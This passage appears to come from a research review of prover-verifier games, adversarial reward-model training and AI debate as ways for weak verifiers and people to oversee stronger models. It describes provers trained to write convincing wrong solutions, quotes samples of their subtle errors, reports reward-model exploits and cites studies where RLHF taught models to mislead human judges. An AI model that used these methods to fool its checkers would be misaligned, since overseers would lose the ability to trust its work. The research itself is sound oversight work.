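The CGC reward produced the clearest exception to the rising step count. The verifier again had 1/1,000 of the prover's compute, and each round ended when the sneaky prover was less than 5% accurate and its wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The number of steps this took fell from round 1 to round 3 and began to rise only from round 5, so for several rounds a verifier with more adversarial training was fooled in fewer steps than its predecessor.

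Kirchner and colleagues think the verifier learned to recognise which type of prover wrote a solution instead of checking whether it was right. After round 0, most of the correct solutions in its training data come from helpful provers and most of the wrong ones from sneaky provers. If the two write in different styles, the verifier can get nearly everything right by spotting the style, which is easier than checking arithmetic. Suppose helpful provers write numbered lists and sneaky provers write paragraphs. A verifier that learns to prefer lists will do very well in training, but the next sneaky prover can fool it just by writing wrong solutions as lists.

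To test whether the styles differed, the experimenters trained a very small model, the discriminator, to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. They trained a new discriminator for every 400 steps of the prover's training. They measured its success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that it ranks a random helpful solution as more likely to be helpful than a random sneaky one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A model this small probably relies on surface features of the text.

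With the SRC reward, the AUC came close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last round. With CGC, it remained high from beginning to end. The invented batch above suggests this may be because CGC rewards a sneaky prover for being wrong even before it is convincing, so the two roles can diverge early and develop separate styles. In the actual runs, the sneaky prover's accuracy fell quickly under CGC, while its scores rose more slowly than under SRC.

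The explanation fits the evidence but rests on a comparison of two rewards that also differ in other ways. The first SRC round also produced two easily separable styles, yet training recovered in later rounds. One could test the explanation directly by rewriting all the solutions in one style before the verifier sees them and checking whether the step count then rises. Kirchner and colleagues also acknowledge that CGC may have needed different settings or more rounds.

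The CGC reward also follows Theorem 1 more closely, but the theorem does not cover how long an imperfect verifier may be misled by style.

### What checkable solutions cost

A prover trained only for correctness solves more problems than the helpful prover from the game, but its solutions become hard to follow. In Kirchner and colleagues' comparison run, the solutions grew longer and began to solve each question several times over. Late in training they were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy a model gives up for readable solutions a legibility tax. Kim and Lee put accuracy in that experiment at about 60% for the game and 80% for training on correctness alone.

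The helpful prover's accuracy rose over the rounds, so the game recovered part of the loss. Some of the remaining gap may arise because the prover has to work out the answer and persuade a small verifier in the same solution, where a messy but useful line of thought lowers its score. Kirchner and colleagues proposed letting one model solve the problem in any way and having a second model turn the result into a proof.

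Kim and Lee built this in 2026 with much smaller models. The solver and the translator that rewrites its solutions both start from Llama-2-7b-chat (7 billion parameters), and the verifier starts from Qwen2-1.5B (1.5 billion). They first trained the solver for correctness and froze it. The translator then played both roles, and in the faithful one it had to keep the solver's answer.

Their reward follows SRC with one change. The solver is wrong on 43% of the test problems, and a faithful translator rewarded for being convincing would learn to write persuasive proofs of the solver's wrong answers. So when the solver is wrong, an above-average score counts against the faithful translator. It still has to report the wrong answer, but it has no incentive to make that answer look right.

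The sneaky translator needed more steps in the second round than in the first before its proofs became convincing. Kim and Lee trained for eight rounds but plot only these two, so their results don't show whether the number of steps kept rising. They ended each round once the sneaky translator's average score passed the faithful translator's on problems the solver had answered correctly.

Accuracy on 1,024 test problems came out as follows.

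| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the original game | 22.3% |

The translator loses almost no accuracy, as expected, because its prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to repeat it. The translator repeated the answer 99.8% of the time. Whether its proofs are easier to check is a more interesting question, but Kim and Lee offer only examples as evidence.

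The 22.3% figure also overstates the tax in the original method, which was about 20 percentage points, compared with 35 in Kim and Lee's version. Kim and Lee gave the sneaky prover the correct answer and rescaled the verifier's scores to speed up training. They also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, a different loss for the verifier, new prompts and far weaker models. Their prover could not reason before writing its proof, which they say may be another main cause of the low accuracy.

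In round 4 of Kim and Lee's version of the original game, the sneaky prover still scored lower than the helpful prover after eight passes through the training data, and they stopped the experiment there. Kim and Lee used a different family of models and gave the sneaky prover the answer, but their result agrees with the rising step counts of 2024.

One example shows how the two roles can converge. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. The untrained sneaky translator's deception is obvious. It reaches the right total of 168, adds yesterday's 42 books again to get 210, and ends by saying it is confident that "the verifier will be absolutely convinced". By round 8, it correctly calculates today's figure as 126 but gives that as the answer, leaving out the last addition.

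The faithful translator of round 8 leaves out the same addition. It too works out 126 and then states the answer as 168. Kim and Lee present this proof as an improvement because it is short and direct. It is certainly shorter, but the two proofs now contain the same two steps, and only the final number distinguishes the honest one. A reader who wants to check it has to notice that a sum is missing and work it out alone. The game rewards proofs that this verifier can tell apart, and a verifier that can do the addition itself doesn't need to see it written out.

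Improving a model's written reasoning without lowering its accuracy may not require an opponent. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that when models are trained only on whether their final answers are right, their written reasoning may have little influence on the answer and may not give an outside checker enough information to reach it. Adding rewards for both qualities improved them without lowering accuracy. Because the training included no deceiver, this result doesn't show how the reasoning would hold up against one.

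### Deceivers that alter a single step

In two studies from 2025, the prover and verifier compete over single steps instead of whole solutions. Both studies train a process reward model or critic, which judges each step of a solution, against a generator that corrupts correct steps. The generator supplies wrong steps without human step-by-step labeling, which is expensive.

In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started both players, the generator and the critic, from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. To confirm that a corrupted step was wrong, they had another model complete the solution several times from the original step and several times from the corrupted one. If it succeeded at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the corrupted version, the step counted as an error. The generator won if the critic accepted that step, and otherwise the critic won.

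The researchers matched generators with critics from different rounds, which separates the effect of training the generator from the effect of retraining the critic. Against the initial critic, the initial generator won 20.6% of the time and the round 1 generator won 32.5%, so training made the generator more deceptive towards a fixed opponent. Against the round 1 critic, the round 1 generator won only 13.2% of the time, so retraining the critic more than cancelled the gain. The round 2 generator won 30.3% of the time against the initial critic, slightly less than the round 1 generator.

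In the second round, Chen and colleagues first trained the round 1 critic further on its contests with the round 1 generator. Its accuracy on ProcessBench, a set of human-labeled steps, fell from 76.8% to 72.0%. They suspect overfitting, because the generator won only 13.2% of the time and the critic had little left to learn from it. A generator that rarely wins is a good sign for the current critic, but it may be a poor source of training data for the next one. They then matched the round 1 generator with the initial critic, which it could beat more often, and trained the initial critic on the data from both rounds. The resulting critic reached 77.7%.

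Average accuracy also doesn't show how the critic changed. The table shows its results on three sets, each with equal numbers of correct and wrong steps. PRM800K and DeltaBench also have human labels, and DeltaBench includes long reasoning from newer models.

| | Initial critic | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, average accuracy | 70.8% | 76.8% | 77.7% |
| PRM800K, correct steps accepted | 67.8% | 59.4% | 74.8% |
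| PRM800K, wrong steps caught | 74.2% | 86.1% | 76.9% |
| DeltaBench, correct steps accepted | 45.9% | 68.4% | 68.2% |
| DeltaBench, wrong steps caught | 64.0% | 49.3% | 52.8% |

On PRM800K, the critic caught many more errors after round 1 but also rejected more correct steps. After round 2, it had lost most of the gain in errors caught but accepted more correct steps than at the start. On DeltaBench, the average rose from 54.9% to 60.5% over the two rounds, entirely because the critic accepted more correct steps. By the end, it caught fewer errors than at the start. A critic trained against a sneaky generator can therefore become more accurate overall but worse at catching errors, at least on reasoning unlike that in its training.

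In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train a generator and a reward model in turns without resetting either one. Each gets five updates while the other stays fixed. Half of the steps the reward model trains on are correct, and the rest come from current and earlier versions of the generator. The generator gets a reward of 1 for a wrong step that the reward model accepts, 0 for a wrong step that it rejects, and −1 for a step that is still correct.

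Juneja and colleagues describe how the generator's errors changed over training on one problem about rolling a die. At first it miscounted the odd faces. Midway through training, its steps were internally consistent but misread the question, for instance by doubling every roll when the rules called for doubling only some. Late in training, it took a plain average of probabilities where the problem needed a weighted one. The errors progressed from slips to subtler mistakes, as they should with an opponent that is learning, but this is a single example, and they give no figures for how often the reward model missed each type of error.

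Models that used the finished reward model to check their steps on mathematics benchmarks scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average than with the best rival reward model. However, it tended to pass steps that apply a theorem where its conditions do not hold, such as a test for alternating series used on a series that does not alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator had difficulty producing errors of this kind. If so, the reward model never had to learn to catch them. Enlarging the generator from 8 to 13 billion parameters improved the results more than enlarging the reward model did, which supports their suspicion.

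### Deceivers that run out of tricks

Unlike grade-school math problems, most requests to a language model have no answer key, so training an attacker requires some other sign that the verifier is mistaken. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) train an attacker to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores poorly, on the theory that a large disagreement usually means the response is bad.

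It found strange weaknesses in three leading reward models of the time. One gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Any reader would notice these faults. Human judges agreed that the attack had worked in 79% to 100% of the cases they saw.

Bukharin and colleagues then ran the attack in rounds against reward models of their own. In each round, they added about 1,000 of the attacker's responses to the training data, marked as worse than ordinary ones, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded, and further rounds brought little benefit. In ordinary training, a language model could also train against the new reward models for two to three times as many steps before its quality began to suffer.

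The attacker stopped succeeding sooner here than in the mathematics experiments, but its search was also narrower. It looked for responses on which the two reward models disagreed, so it could not find a flaw they shared. Its responses were not very varied, and adding many more than 1,000 of them made the final language model worse. One attack method failing after two rounds is a weaker result than three attackers failing with different rewards, two of which depended on the correct answers.

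None of these studies follows the same attacker for long against both a frozen verifier and an updated one. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) makes this comparison in a simpler setting, with a search program as the attacker. At each of 250 steps, the attacker tries 16 small changes to a computer program and moves to the version the verifier scores highest. The experiment covers 40 tasks and measures the programs' true quality separately.

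In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, an attacker facing a frozen verifier took about 15 steps to find programs that the verifier permanently overrated, and their true quality stuck at 0.178. With a second verifier, which was corrected each round using the programs' real results, true quality reached 0.297 and was still rising at the last step. The same search reached 0.869 against a verifier that was always right, so regular correction closed only a small part of the gap between the frozen verifier and the perfect one. The paper attributes the remaining gap to the corrected verifier's limited capacity, since it judges programs by a few shallow features.

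The corrected verifier also began to err in the opposite direction. The frozen verifier overrated the attacker's programs by 0.037, whereas the corrected one underrated them by 0.101. It had come to give low scores to everything in the region where the attacker was searching, including programs that deserved higher ones. This is the safer mistake for a verifier meant to keep bad work out, but it would penalize a helpful prover whose honest solutions happened to resemble a deceiver's.

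## Whether people and other models could spot the sneaky solutions

Kirchner and colleagues also showed their provers' solutions to GPT-4 and to human contractors. While the verifier became harder to fool, the wrong solutions that still fooled it seemed to become harder for people to spot.

These trends are compatible, because a stricter verifier lets fewer crude errors through, and people may also miss the errors that remain. Later sneaky provers were also trained for longer, which could have made their errors subtler.

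Whether people end up safer depends on how fast the verifier improves and how fast the errors become harder for people to spot. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker's chance of fooling the verifier falls from 90% to 30%, while the chance that a person misses the error rises from 20% to 40%. The attacker then gets past both in 12% of cases instead of 18%. If people came to miss 60% of the errors, the rate would be 18% again.

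### What the errors looked like

GPT-4 rated the validity of small portions of each solution. Over the rounds, the average rating for the sneaky prover's solutions rose, but the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low. GPT-4 could therefore still find a bad passage in a typical solution from the late rounds, although the rest had become sounder. For example, if sound portions score 1 and bad ones score 0, a six-portion solution averages 0.5 with three bad portions and 0.83 with one, but its lowest rating is 0 either way. Longer solutions could also explain part of the rise, since one bad portion in twelve gives an average of 0.92.

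In one published sample from late in round 0, John takes three exams in three hours, and the problem is to find the length of the third. The first lasts 45 minutes and the second twice as long, which leaves 180 − 135 = 45 minutes. The sneaky solution sets the problem up correctly but gets three of its four calculations wrong: it gives 45 + 90 as 110, 3 × 60 as 150, and 150 − 110 as 33. A reader who checks just one of the four has a good chance of finding an error.

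In a sample from late in round 3, Tom and Jerry paint rooms with a total area of 1,150 square feet and share the cost. A gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet, so they need three gallons and pay $75 each. The sneaky solution adds up the areas correctly but gives 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It then rounds up to four gallons, which would be correct for 3.25, and gets $100 each. The division is the only mistake, and a hurried reader may well not check it.

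OpenAI shows two sneaky solutions to a problem about the age of Shawna's father. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and the father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In round 1, the solution reaches 5 × 9 but gives the result as 36. In round 3, it calculates Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications in round 3 are right, so the reader has to go back to the question to notice that the 5 in 3 × 5 should be Aliya's age, 3.

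Some late samples still have obvious errors, however. In another problem from round 3, Bart burns 5 logs a day from November 1 through February 28, and each tree yields 75 logs. He needs to cut down 8 trees. In the sneaky solution, November has 11 days, 28 minus 11 is 14 days, and 70 / 75 is 16.67, so he needs 17 trees. The round 3 verifier gave this solution a high score, but most people would reject it at the first step.

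### Two campaigns with human judges

Kirchner and colleagues ran two sets of human tests, and only the smaller one included the sneaky prover.

| | Main campaign | Earlier pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors | 75, minus 4 who did no better than chance | 10 |
| Time limit per solution | 45 seconds | 1 minute |
| Main sources of solutions | Helpful prover, starting model, prover trained only for correctness | Sneaky prover, prover trained only for convincingness |
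| Order | Random assignment | Round by round, over a month |
| Accuracy over the rounds | Rose for the helpful prover | Fell for the sneaky prover; no significant change for the other |

The main campaign produced 15,983 judgements. Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each model and worked for at most four hours, without a calculator, scratch paper or feedback on their verdicts. They judged the helpful prover's solutions from later training rounds more accurately and more quickly. By the end of training, they judged its solutions as well as the starting model's, even though it solved many more problems. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when judging solutions from a model trained only for correctness as when judging less optimized solutions.

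Because half of the solutions were wrong, this campaign did test whether people can spot mistakes, but only unintentional ones.

All the human evidence on deliberate errors comes from the pilot. The contractors' accuracy on sneaky solutions was comparatively high at first, which fits the crude errors in the round 0 sample, and then fell. Because they judged the rounds in order over a month, the fall could reflect changes in the contractors as well as in the solutions. If practice made them better at spotting errors, the true decline was steeper than the measured one. Fatigue, on the other hand, could have lowered their accuracy even if the solutions had stayed the same. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that either practice or fatigue affected the data.

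People may learn less from practice if nobody tells them when they are wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. An assistant that always argued for the wrong answer persuaded people 21% of the time if they learned the right answer after each conversation, and 48% of the time if they didn't. If the pilot contractors also worked without feedback, fatigue is a more serious worry than improvement from practice, although a month of checking sums could still make someone faster.

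The same ten contractors also judged solutions from three rounds of the convincingness-only prover, in the same order, and their accuracy did not change significantly. General fatigue should have lowered their accuracy here too, unless these solutions happened to become easier to judge. This is weak evidence that the decline on sneaky solutions was real, but ten people may have provided too little data to detect a change.

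Kirchner and colleagues report the decline in their abstract next to the improvement on helpful solutions, and describe the pilot's flaws in an appendix. The decline deserves much less weight than the improvement. Repeating the test with the main campaign's design, with sneaky solutions from all rounds in random order, would separate any real decline from the effects of learning and fatigue.

### Whether small verifiers can stand in for people

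An argument that is clear to a small model is plausibly also clear to a person in a hurry. Neither can follow a long, disorganised argument, so both benefit when a prover takes small steps in a sensible order. Both may also miss one bad step among many good ones. Kirchner and colleagues were still surprised at how well the results seemed to carry over to people.

Their own data also contain signs that verifiers and people can respond differently. The claim that November has 11 days got past a verifier but would fool hardly anyone. Training provers only to be convincing made verifiers somewhat more robust but had no detectable effect on people. The experimenters did not test the provers trained with the CGC reward on people. Kim and Lee did not test their translated proofs on people either, though they recommend doing so. Even among models, researchers have not properly specified how to measure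 whether a weaker one can follow a stronger one's reasoning, according to *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026).

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, directly measured how much models and people agree. They asked 19 undergraduates and three language models to judge answers to 40 competition mathematics problems, and scored agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When the raters saw only the final answer and the models had to reply immediately, kappa was 0.065. It rose to 0.481 when the models could reason first, and was 0.501 when both groups saw a written solution.

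Zhu and colleagues conclude that models are a reasonable substitute for people of similar ability. The written solutions raised the models' accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%, but the students were slightly less accurate with the solutions (80.9%) than without them (83.6%). So a solution that helps a weak checker may do little for a reader who can work out the answer alone.

The verifier and people may also agree less often on sneaky solutions than on ordinary ones, because a sneaky prover can exploit the verifier's own blind spots as well as those it shares with people. Retraining removes some of the blind spots that people don't share. If the shared ones take longer to remove, the errors that remain in later rounds will be harder for people to spot, as the pilot suggests.

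### Training that made errors more convincing

Preference training can make a model's errors harder to catch even when nobody instructs it to deceive. Zhu and colleagues tested Tulu 3.1 8B, an open model, at different stages of its training. They looked at grade-school problems where model raters had accepted a wrong answer before seeing an explanation. After supervised fine-tuning, the explanations led the raters to reject 71.7% of these answers. After direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, the raters rejected only 60.2%.

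Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found a larger effect on people. They trained small models to win approval from automatic stand-ins for human raters and compared each model before and after training. In one task, the models answered questions about long stories, and 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer with the story at hand. In the other, the models wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests on it. The judges did not know which version of the model had produced the work.

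RLHF barely improved correctness. On story questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, people accepted 41.0% of its answers before training and 65.1% after. With a second reward model, the rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. On programming problems, the rate rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence from the stories, and wrote less readable programs that passed the simple tests people tended to try.

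These results may not apply to ordinary RLHF. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) points out that the reward models were never given the stories, and that the training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The critics repeated the training with the full stories, a newer language model and one of the reward models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign that the model was exploiting the reward. The exploitation also disappeared when they used the newer model with the shortened stories, so truncation can't be the whole explanation. They did not repeat the human tests.

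These flaws matter less for sneaky provers. A model that can't see the story has little chance of being right, so it gains mainly by making its answers persuasive. A sneaky prover is in much the same position because it earns nothing for a correct solution. Under such incentives, training against an automatic judge made errors more convincing to people as well. But Wen and colleagues never updated their reward models in response, so they tested only what happens within one round.

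### Deceivers that had only instructions

As a baseline without training, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, told a model to deceive. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the right answers to the 198 expert-written multiple-choice science questions in GPQA Diamond and asked it to defend a wrong answer to each. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which didn't know about these instructions, could challenge it for up to 12 turns before deciding.

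Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 runs, or 6.1%. When the instructions also mentioned that the verifier was a smaller model and asked for a consistently convincing defence, the number rose to 18, or 9.1%. The difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.307).

Haiku is easier to fool in general than these low rates suggest. When Sonnet answered the same questions in good faith, Haiku accepted 7 of its 47 wrong first answers (14.9%) unchanged. Haiku probably accepted honest mistakes more often than deliberate ones because honest mistakes occur on the hardest questions, where Haiku is also weak, while the deceptive prover had to defend wrong answers to easy questions too. On 513 questions from a harder benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32.1% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and only 25.0% of its right ones. Zhang and colleagues did not try the deceptive prover on that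 benchmark, and no people took part in any of these tests.

People who cannot check an answer themselves may do worse. *When AI Persuades* (2026) studied more than 200 participants and found that they trusted deliberately misleading explanations of wrong answers almost as much as honest ones.

Whether people spot a wrong answer may depend as much on what they are shown as on the deceiver's skill. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates difficult entrance-exam problems with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Their figures imply that participants accepted about 53% of the wrong answers when they saw the answer alone, 58% when they also read an argument for it, and 47% when they read arguments both for and against it, as the judge of a debate does. Each group had 25 people, who each judged four wrong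 answers, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

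## Debaters strengthened by best-of-n selection

Raising *n* in best-of-*n* selection makes debaters more persuasive without training them, so experimenters can test whether the judge then makes more or fewer mistakes. Results from 2024 favoured honest debaters, at least in reading comprehension. Experiments from 2026 suggest that having an opponent matters a great deal, much more than making that opponent stronger.

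### How hard a given n pushes

Researchers usually express the strength of selection as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the selected outputs have moved from what the model ordinarily writes. It is the average, over selected outputs, of the logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made them. The usual formula for best-of-*n* is

$$\text{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

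measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

To derive it, rank all the outputs a model might produce by the judge's score, and let *u* run from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The best of *n* samples ranks below *u* only if all *n* of them do, which has probability *u*<sup>*n*</sup>. Its density at *u* is therefore *nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup>, against 1 for an ordinary sample, and

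$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

At *n* = 10 this gives 1.40 nats, so a typical selected output is about four times as likely as before. The last column of the table is for an output that the model writes once in a thousand attempts and that the judge prefers to all others.

| *n* | Divergence (nats) | Chance of selecting from the model's best 10% | Chance of selecting the 1-in-1,000 output |
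|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 34% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 65% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 2.05 | 88% | 2.0% |
| 32 | 2.50 | 97% | 3.2% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | almost 100% | 63% |

The formula assumes that the model rarely produces the same output twice. If a model has only two equally likely outputs, selection can at most double the chance of the better one, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses a case like this to show that the formula can overstate the true divergence without limit. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) therefore treats the formula as an upper bound.

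The effect of selection on quality depends on the scorer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model stand in for true human preferences and trained smaller ones on its judgements. They then selected answers with a small model and graded them with the large one. With *d* for the square root of the divergence, the true score followed

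$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

which rises until *d* = α/2β and then falls, because further selection mostly finds answers that the small model overrates. They fitted this curve on values of *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Reinforcement learning followed a different curve from best-of-n selection and used far more divergence to achieve the same improvement, so two nats of selection are not equivalent to two nats of training. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the true score against the small model's score, which is the main reason to hope that the effects of selection can predict the effects of training.

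*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds the size of the scorer's training set as a variable. Performance grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons the scorer was trained on and *K* is the divergence. At some point, more selection therefore stops helping unless the scorer also gets more data. Both laws describe scorers trained on comparisons, whereas most debate judges are general-purpose language models that are only given instructions.

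### More persuasive debaters, more accurate judges

Khan and colleagues applied best-of-*n* to debates about short stories that the judge could not read. A debater wrote *n* versions of its next argument. Since both sides spoke at once, the program put each version into the transcript next to the dummy reply "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." GPT-4-Turbo, which could not see the story either, then estimated the probability that the debater's answer was right, and the debater used the version that scored highest. GPT-4-Turbo was also the main judge, so the procedure selected directly for arguments that would persuade the judge.

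Twenty debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of selection or self-criticism, played a tournament. Khan and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A debater rated 100 points above its opponent is expected to win 64% of the time, and one rated 200 points above is expected to win 76%. Each debater got one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong answers.

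Almost every debater did better when arguing for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. When each debater played a copy of itself, the judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. With GPT-4-Turbo debaters at *n* = 16, accuracy reached 76%, compared with 48% for a judge that saw no arguments and 92.5% for one that read the story. The dishonest side still won about a quarter of these debates.

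In consultancy, by contrast, best-of-*n* selection helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right answers for a given *n*. Judge accuracy fell as *n* rose, and was only 54% at *n* = 16. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already made the models good at defending correct answers, which left them more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

The dishonest side had more room for improvement in debate as well. Among 16 candidate arguments, the gap between the best and the worst was wider for dishonest debaters, so selection had more bad arguments to discard. Honest debaters still pulled ahead, probably in large part because of quotations. A program checked every quotation against the story and marked whether it was verified, and selection favoured arguments with more verified quotations. A debater with the right answer usually has better passages to choose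 from. The judge's accuracy rose when it saw only quotations and fell when it saw only arguments without them. Khan and colleagues expect a liar to do much better where nothing can be verified, since it could invent another version of the story.

The trend across all 20 debaters mostly reflects differences between the underlying models, which affected persuasiveness more than *n* did. The trend also held among GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 debaters that differed in *n*. It was weaker when a different model, GPT-4-Base, selected the arguments.

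Increasing *n* barely made the strongest debaters more persuasive, so the experiment can't show how a much more persuasive pair would affect the judge. GPT-3.5-Turbo with *n* = 16 beat the same model with *n* = 1 in 77% of debates, but GPT-4-Turbo with *n* = 16 won only 53% against *n* = 4 and 50% against *n* = 8. Doubling *n* to 32 brought no further gain, though Khan and colleagues had also made sampling more random at *n* = 32, which may have hurt the arguments.

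These models also tended to concede when they had to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues reduced this tendency by adjusting the prompts, but it is unclear whether a model without it would follow the same trend.

### What human judges add

Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 21 people, who gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. With GPT-4-Turbo arguing at *n* = 16, they were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. They were right 60% of the time when they saw no arguments.

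To vary persuasiveness, the researchers also showed people debates between two weaker models, and accuracy was lower than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models. This agrees with the trend for model judges, but it compares different models rather than different amounts of selection. The GPT-4 experiments ranged from no selection to *n* = 16, and people's accuracy stayed between 86% and 92%. Each experiment used different questions and often different prompts, so a small effect of *n* could easily have gone unnoticed. The two weaker models also persuaded people about equally well, despite a gap of 139 Elo points with model judges, so what persuades a model may not persuade a person to the same degree.

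Poor evidence from the honest debater was the most common reason human judges chose the wrong answer in a debate, accounting for 67% of cases. The dishonest debater often won because its opponent missed a decisive quotation. In consultancy, where no opponent could supply the missing passage, 74% of errors involved a judge who failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

More recent evidence from human participants fits the consultancy result. Jones and colleagues compared human and AI persuaders in 2026 and found that arguing for the truth helped the AI less than it helped the humans. They suggest that this advantage may shrink further as AI becomes more persuasive, although the models may simply have been more persuasive whichever side they took. Participants talked to a single persuader, with no opponent to point out errors, so the finding doesn't contradict the trend in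 debate.

### Other tasks in 2024

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether the pattern held beyond stories. They rated five debaters (Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and Gemini Pro 1.5 with *n* = 4) on several kinds of question. In "extractive" tasks, only the debaters could read the source text, as in Khan and colleagues' experiments. In "closed" tasks, such as mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

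| | Extractive tasks | Closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of defending the right answer | Present, and slightly larger for stronger debaters | Present, with no clear trend |
| Judge accuracy with stronger debaters | Higher | Little difference |

The debaters' skill mattered less in closed tasks, perhaps because a judge that can work on the question directly depends less on what they say. Even in extractive tasks, the gains were smaller and less consistent than in the earlier study.

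Raising *n* from 1 to 4 in best-of-*n* selection seemed to make Gemini Pro 1.5 more persuasive but did not significantly change judge accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call this a mildly negative sign for debate training. The test was weak, though, because *n* was small and the debater's own model picked the most persuasive argument, so the selection did not target the judge's particular weaknesses.

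The debate transcripts show that an honest debater can argue well and still lose because of the judge's mistakes. In 11 of 12 wrong verdicts on a logic task, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's case.

### Selecting the proposer, critic and rebuttal separately

The 2024 experiments strengthened both debaters at once, so they couldn't show which side's improvement mattered. In 2026 Arcadia Alignment varied each debater's strength separately, using open-ended problems whose solutions a computer can check. The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles about patterns in coloured grids) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs). The group chose problems that the proposer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only sometimes solved.

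The full procedure works as follows.

1. The proposer writes 50 solutions to a problem. A critic writes 50 critiques of each solution, and the proposer answers each critique with 20 rebuttals.
2. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, reads each exchange and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. Its probability of answering "yes" is the score.
3. The program works backwards from the scores. It favours rebuttals that raise the score, which gives every critique a value, and then favours critiques that lower it, which gives every solution a value.
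4. It applies best-of-*n* to the solutions and calculates the chance that the selected one is correct.

This takes about 52,500 debater outputs per question and costs around $500, but the group can then change the strength of selection for each role without generating new outputs.

The outcome measure is proposer accuracy, the share of selected solutions that are correct. If the win rate rises while proposer accuracy falls, selection is finding wrong solutions that fool the judge. This happened on the LiveCodeBench problems when the proposer faced the judge alone and *n* rose from 1 to 20. On the ARC puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so the judge was quite useful there, though weak on LiveCodeBench.

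Adding a critic countered the hacking on LiveCodeBench and Lean, lowering win rates and raising accuracy. But increasing the critic's best-of-*m* selection from *m* = 1 to 10 made no detectable difference in any of the three domains. An invented example shows how both results are possible. Suppose the judge alone scores a wrong solution at 0.8 and a correct one at 0.6, so the wrong one wins. Depending on which of three critiques the judge sees, the wrong solution then scores 0.7, 0.4 or 0.1, and the correct one 0.6, 0.55 or 0.5. The averages are 0.4 and 0.55, so the correct one wins. Using only the strongest critiques gives scores of 0.1 and 0.5, which widens the margin but doesn't change the winner.

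Even in the unselected case, *m* = 1, the program averages the judge's scores over all 50 critiques of a solution, which removes much of the noise. In a follow-up analysis, Arcadia Alignment separated the effect of this averaging from the effect of selecting the harshest critiques. Averaging had a large effect, and selection had almost none except on LiveCodeBench when there was also a rebuttal. A judge who reads only one critique of a solution would not get the benefit of averaging.

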